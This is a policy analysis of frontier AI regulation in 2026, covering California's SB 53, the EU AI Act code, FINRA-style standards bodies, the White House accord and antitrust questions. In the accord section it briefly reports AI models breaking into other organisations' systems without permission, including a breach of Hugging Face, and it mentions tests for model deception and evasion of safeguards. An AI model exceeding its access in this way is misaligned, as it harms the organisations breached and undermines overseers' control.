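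A better measure is hard to find. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested that companies set shared limits using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training stages. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's objection that three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. Anthropic would rather combine tests of finished models with other evidence, such as AI's share of the work of building new AI systems.

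SB 53 directs the department to favour definitions that a company can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. A definition based on tests of finished models can't be applied before training. A computing threshold can, but it is hard for outsiders to verify because companies usually keep their computing figures secret. Outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's, for example.

This is weak lock-in by the tests in the section on keyboards and railways. California could lower its threshold without waiting for any other state, and companies already know how much computing they use. The threshold stays in place mainly because passing a new law takes time.

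### How Europe presumes compliance

The AI Act states what companies must achieve but leaves much of the method to technical standards. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains how a standard gains legal force. The European Commission asks two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write it. A joint committee drafts the text and adds an annex that matches each of the standard's requirements to a part of the law. Independent consultants check the annex, and national standards bodies vote. If the Commission then cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it can claim a presumption of conformity.

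The company still has to obey the law, but it no longer has to justify each part of its own method. It may use a different method if it can show that the result is adequate. SB 53 applies the same idea on a small scale. California can designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as its own, and a company that follows them then counts as complying with the state's rules.

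No harmonised standard existed for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, when the AI Act's rules for them began to apply in August 2025. The Act provided for a Code of Practice that companies could use to demonstrate compliance until a standard was ready. Independent experts led the drafting, with comments from nearly a thousand participants, including AI companies, researchers and campaign groups. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final code in July 2025, about ten weeks late.

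The drafters narrowed some duties. Early drafts required companies to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but the third draft moved this risk to a list of additional risks to consider. Outside evaluation caused the most heated argument. According to CSIS, the industry complained that requiring it went beyond the AI Act, and Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical safeguards, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final code requires outside evaluators unless a model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the company cannot find suitable experts.

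By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and objected to the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. Meta still had to meet the Act's duties and show in its own way that it did. The maximum fine for breaking these duties is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

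### Why the harmonised standards ran late

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission originally wanted the standards for these by April 2025, but the committee missed the deadline.

Bisconti and Galisai give several technical reasons why such standards are hard to write. A standard normally describes a test that two laboratories can run with the same result, but an AI model can answer the same question differently each time. Companies often use data that others collected and documented poorly. Frequent updates can make a test outdated soon after a product launches. And no single error rate suits every use, because a rate that is acceptable for moderating online comments could be disastrous in medical diagnosis.

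One proposal is to set general standards for testing methods and record-keeping, with separate limits for each industry. This resembles the "frameworks" that committees use when they cannot agree on a complete design, and it leaves the hardest decisions for later.

The EU then postponed some of the law's duties, partly because companies would otherwise have had to comply before the standards were ready. The amendment, called the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It moved the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028.

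That is fair to companies trying to comply, but it weakens the deadline for the next standard. Like the advertisers in the Do Not Track talks, a company that expects a late standard to postpone its duties has less reason to help finish it. But Bisconti and Galisai's technical explanation can account for much of the delay, and companies also have a reason to want the standard finished, because it would tell them what they will have to do.

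The experts faced stronger pressure to finish the Code of Practice. The duties for general-purpose models began on schedule, and the Commission could have written common rules itself if the code had failed. That may help explain why the experts finished only ten weeks late.

### Can a strict law spread?

Congress allowed California to set tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country, and other places later adopted similar limits. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this spread of strict rules the "California effect". Manufacturers that want to sell in a large, strict market have to meet its rules, so they may apply the same design everywhere. They may even support strict rules elsewhere so that their competitors have to pay to comply as well.

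Whether this happens depends on the cost of making two versions. Suppose a company sells a million cars a year, 100,000 of them in California, and a cleaner engine adds $50 to the cost of each car. Fitting it to every car costs $50 million, while fitting it only to the California cars costs $5 million plus the cost of a second production line. If the second line costs $60 million, the company will sell the cleaner car everywhere, but if it costs $20 million, the company will sell the cleaner car only in California.

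Training a separate AI model for California would be very expensive, so a rule about training could spread this way. A published framework spreads even more easily, because anyone can read it. OpenAI wrote one framework in 2026 to satisfy both California and the European Union. But a company can easily withhold a feature or a new model from one region, so rules about release may have less influence abroad.

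Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Following California weakened some of New York's rules and strengthened others. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered some cheaper models trained with the help of larger ones, but legislators dropped that provision and adopted California's threshold. They also lowered the number of casualties that counts as catastrophic from 100 to 50, as in California, and added loss of control over a model to the risks covered. New York kept its shorter reporting deadline.

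CSIS argues that the European and American laws developed together because the same companies and experts worked on them, and it doubts that Europe simply exported its rules to the United States. Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 before working on the European code, and Rishi Bommasani helped write both the code and California's expert report. If so, the laws may resemble one another even though no market forced the others to follow.

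### Three proposals in Congress

A federal law could build on the state laws or replace them. As of 4 December 2026, Congress had passed none of the three major proposals on frontier AI before it. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main differences |
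|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Puts government evaluators inside companies; makes developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others; allows limits on how fast abilities grow |

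None of the three would override stronger state laws. Suppose California's rules rate 6 on the strictness scale from the first section, and a new federal law rates 4. If the federal law only sets a minimum, companies in California still have to meet California's standard, and other states can copy it. If the federal law replaces state rules, the requirement in California falls to 4.

In March 2026 the Trump administration recommended a light national law that would override state AI laws, so that companies would not have to follow different rules in each state. California's SB 53 already does something similar within the state. It overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

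## The White House accord and the planned standards authority

While Congress debated, six companies made a joint safety promise at the White House in September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to set up internal controls, hire outside auditors and have board members oversee the results. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning a private organisation, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), to write shared safety standards. Both efforts followed a July proposal by the head of Google DeepMind.

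### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July, Hassabis called for an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates stockbrokers. His proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, would have AI companies provide most of the money and would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers on the board.

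The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model. Its developer would share it with the body up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, signs of deception, and attempts to get around safeguards. Sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, all frontier models, American or foreign, would have to pass them before anyone could offer them in the United States. Weaker models, such as those from most universities and start-ups, would be exempt.

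A threshold based on test results would cover capable models that fall below California's limit on computing power. Hassabis also wanted the body to replace outdated tests, perhaps every quarter, and eventually to write secret tests of its own. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

The voluntary stage is the weakest part of the plan, because a company that waits for the tests gives a head start to any rival that doesn't. The head start is smaller if the company can prepare for release while the tests run.

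The proposal quickly won support. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it and that Altman and Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former Trump adviser who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. Bengio accepted the practical case for a voluntary start but wanted a precise plan for making the system mandatory.

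### How FINRA makes brokers comply

FINRA writes rules for brokerage firms, inspects the firms, and can fine, suspend or expel those that break the rules. A firm that trades securities for the public generally has to be a member, so it cannot escape the rules by resigning, and expulsion usually ends its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency in charge of financial markets, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

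Compulsory membership matters most when fines are low. Brad Bennett, a former FINRA enforcement chief whom Kahn quotes, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year, and a firm that cuts corners pays a $6 million fine every three years, or $2 million a year on average. The firm saves $8 million a year. If cutting corners also brings a 5 percent yearly chance of expulsion from a business worth $300 million, the expected cost rises by $15 million a year, and complying becomes cheaper.

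But the firm must believe that FINRA would really expel it. FINRA can label high-risk firms "restricted" to warn investors, but in the first year it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 firms deserved the label. SLCG advises lawyers in securities cases, so it may benefit from finding bad brokers, but it based its list on public records of complaints and violations.

FINRA's authority also depends on the government. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC could review the decision. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) describes a paper by the law professor Kevin Frazier on whether an AI version of FINRA would be constitutional. According to Kahn, the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to bodies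 like FINRA. A private AI regulator that could keep models off the market would therefore probably need the SEC's supervision or a new law.

FINRA limits the industry's influence by requiring more public members than industry representatives on its board. But Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that FINRA has asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold the majority. If the SEC agrees, it will end a safeguard that dates from a 1996 enforcement case against FINRA's predecessor.

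### From a federal plan to a private one

The Trump administration considered a similar body for AI. Less than a week after Hassabis's essay, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) carried Bloomberg's report of the plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The SEC would have supervised the new body. Officials then circulated a draft executive order, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that it had stalled by August.

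Accounts differ on why the order stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says it did not win enough support within the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) says it stalled because Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Both could be true, since the executives' opposition may have influenced officials. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government did more.

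OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on Hassabis's idea. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to launch SAFA by early 2027, without government oversight. By early December, they had apparently not announced a launch.

李 gives the fullest account of the plan. SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors, and specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. The founders had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself or leave that to the Commerce Department's CAISI, which some of them thought had too few resources.

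| | FINRA | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | Writes rules and inspects firms | Would write standards and certify auditors; own testing undecided |
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers who serve the public | Undecided |
| Government oversight | SEC | None planned |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not announced |
| Board | More public than industry members | Composition not announced |

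SAFA therefore resembles FINRA mainly in the work it would do. It would start without compulsory membership or a supervising agency, which are the main reasons a broker can't ignore FINRA. INPO, the nuclear operators' organisation, couldn't close a plant either, but it could take its concerns to a regulator with that power.

The choice of leaders could affect SAFA's independence. The founders discussed former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and two former White House technology advisers, among others, for senior posts. Possible scientific advisers included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. Both have relevant expertise, but METR could need SAFA's certification, and OpenAI would have to follow SAFA's standards. The founders had not yet contacted some of the candidates.

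### What the six companies promised

On 29 September, President Trump and the six companies signed a two-page document. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives its title as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using Trump's preferred name for AI. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

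The signatories include Nvidia, best known for AI chips, but not Microsoft or Amazon, which both belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Microsoft's absence is surprising because its chief executive had endorsed Hassabis's stricter proposal in July.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four commitments.

1. **Controls:** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. It must cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and prevent models from breaking into other systems.
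2. **Internal checks:** A separate team within the company tests whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. **Outside checks:** An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. **Board oversight:** An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

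Large companies already organise their financial controls in much this way. It has an advantage over a single internal safety team because a manager who wants to hide a problem must also get it past an outsider and a board committee. The first commitment also responds to real accidents. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents during testing.

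But the four commitments do not define a level of risk at which a company must stop, and each company designs the controls that its auditor will check. As with Responsible Care's outside certification, an auditor could truthfully report that the controls work as intended even if they would let a dangerous model through.

The accord could still make a difference at companies with poor safety records, such as xAI. It would change less at Anthropic, which was already working with METR.

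The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards and best practices. The document says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. Zuckerberg told reporters that the agreement was "a start". Zuckerberg and Huang had opposed a federal body but signed this document, probably because it leaves the details to each company. SAFA's founders could set stricter rules because they don't need Meta's or Nvidia's agreement, though their rules would then cover fewer companies.

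### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December, after the companies met Trump's AI task force, the White House published five deadlines, listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The White House statement names SpaceX in place of xAI.

| What each company has to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
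| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These dates make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, because outsiders can check whether it has published a plan and ask it to name its auditor. It will be much harder for them to judge whether the plan or the auditor is any good.

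The minimum standards are internal, so each of the six companies could set a different minimum. The deadlines do not specify which risks the standards must cover or how well the controls must work. One company could require a person to review every warning from its monitoring system and another only one in a hundred, and both would have a standard by 31 January.

The auditors also have no deadline for finishing. A company can meet the December date by signing a contract, even if the first audit takes two years. A model released during that time might be out of date before anyone learns the result. According to Mascellino, the auditors report to the board committee, and the four commitments do not appear to require publication of the findings.

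The order of the deadlines creates another difficulty, because companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards. An auditor hired early can warn a company about gaps in its plans, but one that helps write the standards will later have to judge its own advice. Companies could avoid this by hiring one firm to advise on the standards and another to do the audit. SAFA's certification scheme could set rules on such conflicts, but the auditors would start work before it existed.

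### What could happen to a company that breaks its promise

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. California could still fine a company for not following its new controls if the company includes them in the safety framework that the state's SB 53 requires. A company can avoid this by keeping the controls in a separate document.

Lawsuits offer another route. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over its model's breach of Hugging Face, and that Anthropic has warned investors about unpredictable legal claims. A written promise to prevent such breaches might help a future plaintiff argue that the company knew of the danger. But a lawsuit can only follow harm, so it might come too late for the worst accidents.

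Stock exchanges could add some pressure too. Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) describes a proposal to require a yearly independent examination and public reports on companies' AI risk policies and safeguards. The White House deadlines include neither a recurring examination nor public reporting. But an AI company that disliked the rules could list its shares on another exchange. The pressure would be stronger if the larger exchanges adopted the same standard.

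### The case for letting the industry regulate itself

Supporters of self-regulation argue that the industry has the people and computers needed to test advanced models, and that the government doesn't. Hassabis wanted industry money partly to hire world-class specialists. Frazier also thinks existing government systems are poorly suited to detecting the risks or judging companies' safeguards. CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months, which supports this view.

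A private body can also change a test without waiting for new legislation, which is an advantage given how quickly SWE-bench Verified lost its value. An administration that rejects licensing may also accept a voluntary scheme sooner than a compulsory one. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step in many ways but finds that it leaves questions unanswered.

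These arguments are good reasons for industry experts to help design tests, but weaker reasons to leave enforcement to the industry. A government agency could pay a private laboratory to run the tests and still decide what happens when a model fails.

### Is self-regulation too weak?

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, argues from the history of financial regulation that self-regulatory bodies can have a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

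The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares industry funding with the funding of credit-rating agencies. Bond issuers paid the agencies to rate their bonds, which damaged public trust in the ratings during the 2008 financial crisis. An AI company that pays its own auditor could likewise favour the most agreeable one. A shared fund that assigned auditors to companies would weaken auditors' incentive to be lenient, because no single company could reward them with more work.

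The council's experts propose a more thorough separation. People without industry funding would define what counts as safe and as tested. AI companies would pay only for shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, the consortium behind AILuminate. The experts also want guaranteed access to models, because companies currently decide whether to grant access with each release.

Even a well-funded and independent body would have trouble measuring the risks. Benchmarks saturate, and a developer may change a model the day after it is certified. If the body tested every leading model before release, it would also hold a list of the models' most harmful abilities, which would make it a target for foreign spies. FINRA's inspectors have never had to protect anything comparable, so an AI regulator could copy FINRA's structure and still need to work very differently.

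### Could it shut out smaller developers?

Other critics fear that a standards body would have too much power over the founders' competitors. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accused the largest American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He said AI did need guardrails and that the dispute was about who wrote them.

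A uniform requirement can burden a small company much more than a large one. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion and 10 percent for one that brings in $200 million. Hassabis's exemption for weaker models would solve this for most start-ups, but not for a small company that builds a frontier model cheaply.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also concerned that a safety body might demand stronger evidence from them before release. The demand could be reasonable, because they cannot recall copies already downloaded, whereas a company that keeps its model on its own computers can correct a fault or withdraw the model. Such a rule would protect the public, but it would also help the three founders, which compete with open-weight models. Outsiders could struggle to tell which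 motive had produced it.

According to 李, SAFA's founders do not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of evaluations. This spares those developers an immediate expense. But the founders may also write the standards without these developers, who could become subject to them once their models are more capable. Hassabis's plan to give open-source representatives seats on the board would partly solve this problem, but it is unknown whether SAFA will adopt it.

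Both criticisms can be correct at once. A club of three companies could be lenient about the risks its members share and strict about those that mainly affect their competitors. Public supervision would help with both problems because an agency could reject rules that were too lax or served mainly to exclude rivals.

### When competition law allows rivals to agree

American competition law lets rivals write standards together. Courts usually weigh a standard's benefits against any harm to competition. But agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are generally illegal, whatever the reason. A shared test for biological risks therefore carries little legal danger, but a promise by rivals to train fewer models might look like a limit on output.

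Safety is not a complete defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding prevented cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful.

How a group makes its decisions also matters. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the standards association and vote against including it, and won by four votes. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied to their actions, even though they had raised safety concerns about plastic. If SAFA adopted a rule that kept open-weight models off the market, a court might also examine who had voted for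 it.

A 2004 law gives standards bodies some protection from antitrust liability if they are open and balanced, but it doesn't protect the companies that take part. Government supervision can protect the companies as well. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court let brokers keep fixed commissions, normally a clear antitrust violation, because the SEC had the power to review them. SAFA would operate without federal oversight, so it would not have this possible protection.

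On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the idea. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claim that this public support was an unlawful agreement between competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

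The subscribers have to show that the companies agreed to something. Executives can publicly express the same opinion without having made a deal, and each could have practical reasons to want a slowdown only if rivals slow down too. But a court may treat their public statements as evidence of an agreement if the companies then act in parallel. Coordinating a pause would therefore make it more effective but also increase the companies' legal risk.

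Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce put the question to antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Altman's view seems right for shared tests, incident reports and auditor qualifications, which rivals in other industries have standardised without special permission. Amodei has a stronger case on an agreed pause. Guidance tells companies when federal agencies are likely to sue, but it doesn't stop private customers from suing. Congress could pass an exemption. The government could also try the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a government-approved voluntary agreement. It used the Act in 2020 to let companies coordinate the distribution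 of medical supplies during the pandemic. An exemption limited to safety measures would carry less risk than a general one, under which companies might also discuss prices or launch dates.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November, six weeks after the White House accord, a different group of six countries and ten companies, gathered by France, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026).

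| | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Ten, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI |
| Governments | United States | Six, including France and Canada |
| Outside checks | An auditor or evaluator for every company | Testing "where appropriate" |
| Deadlines | December 2026 and January 2027 | None |
| Common limits on risk | None | None |

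The accord is now more specific than the Paris Call, because every signatory has to hire an auditor by a certain date. The Call's words "where appropriate" let a company decide that outside testing isn't appropriate for its next model. The Call's main advantage is a promise to share alerts about serious incidents. An alert takes little effort to send and can help a rival fix the same fault, so companies have more reason to keep this promise than one that delays a product. But Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign the Call, so the alerts may not reach some of the companies that most need them.
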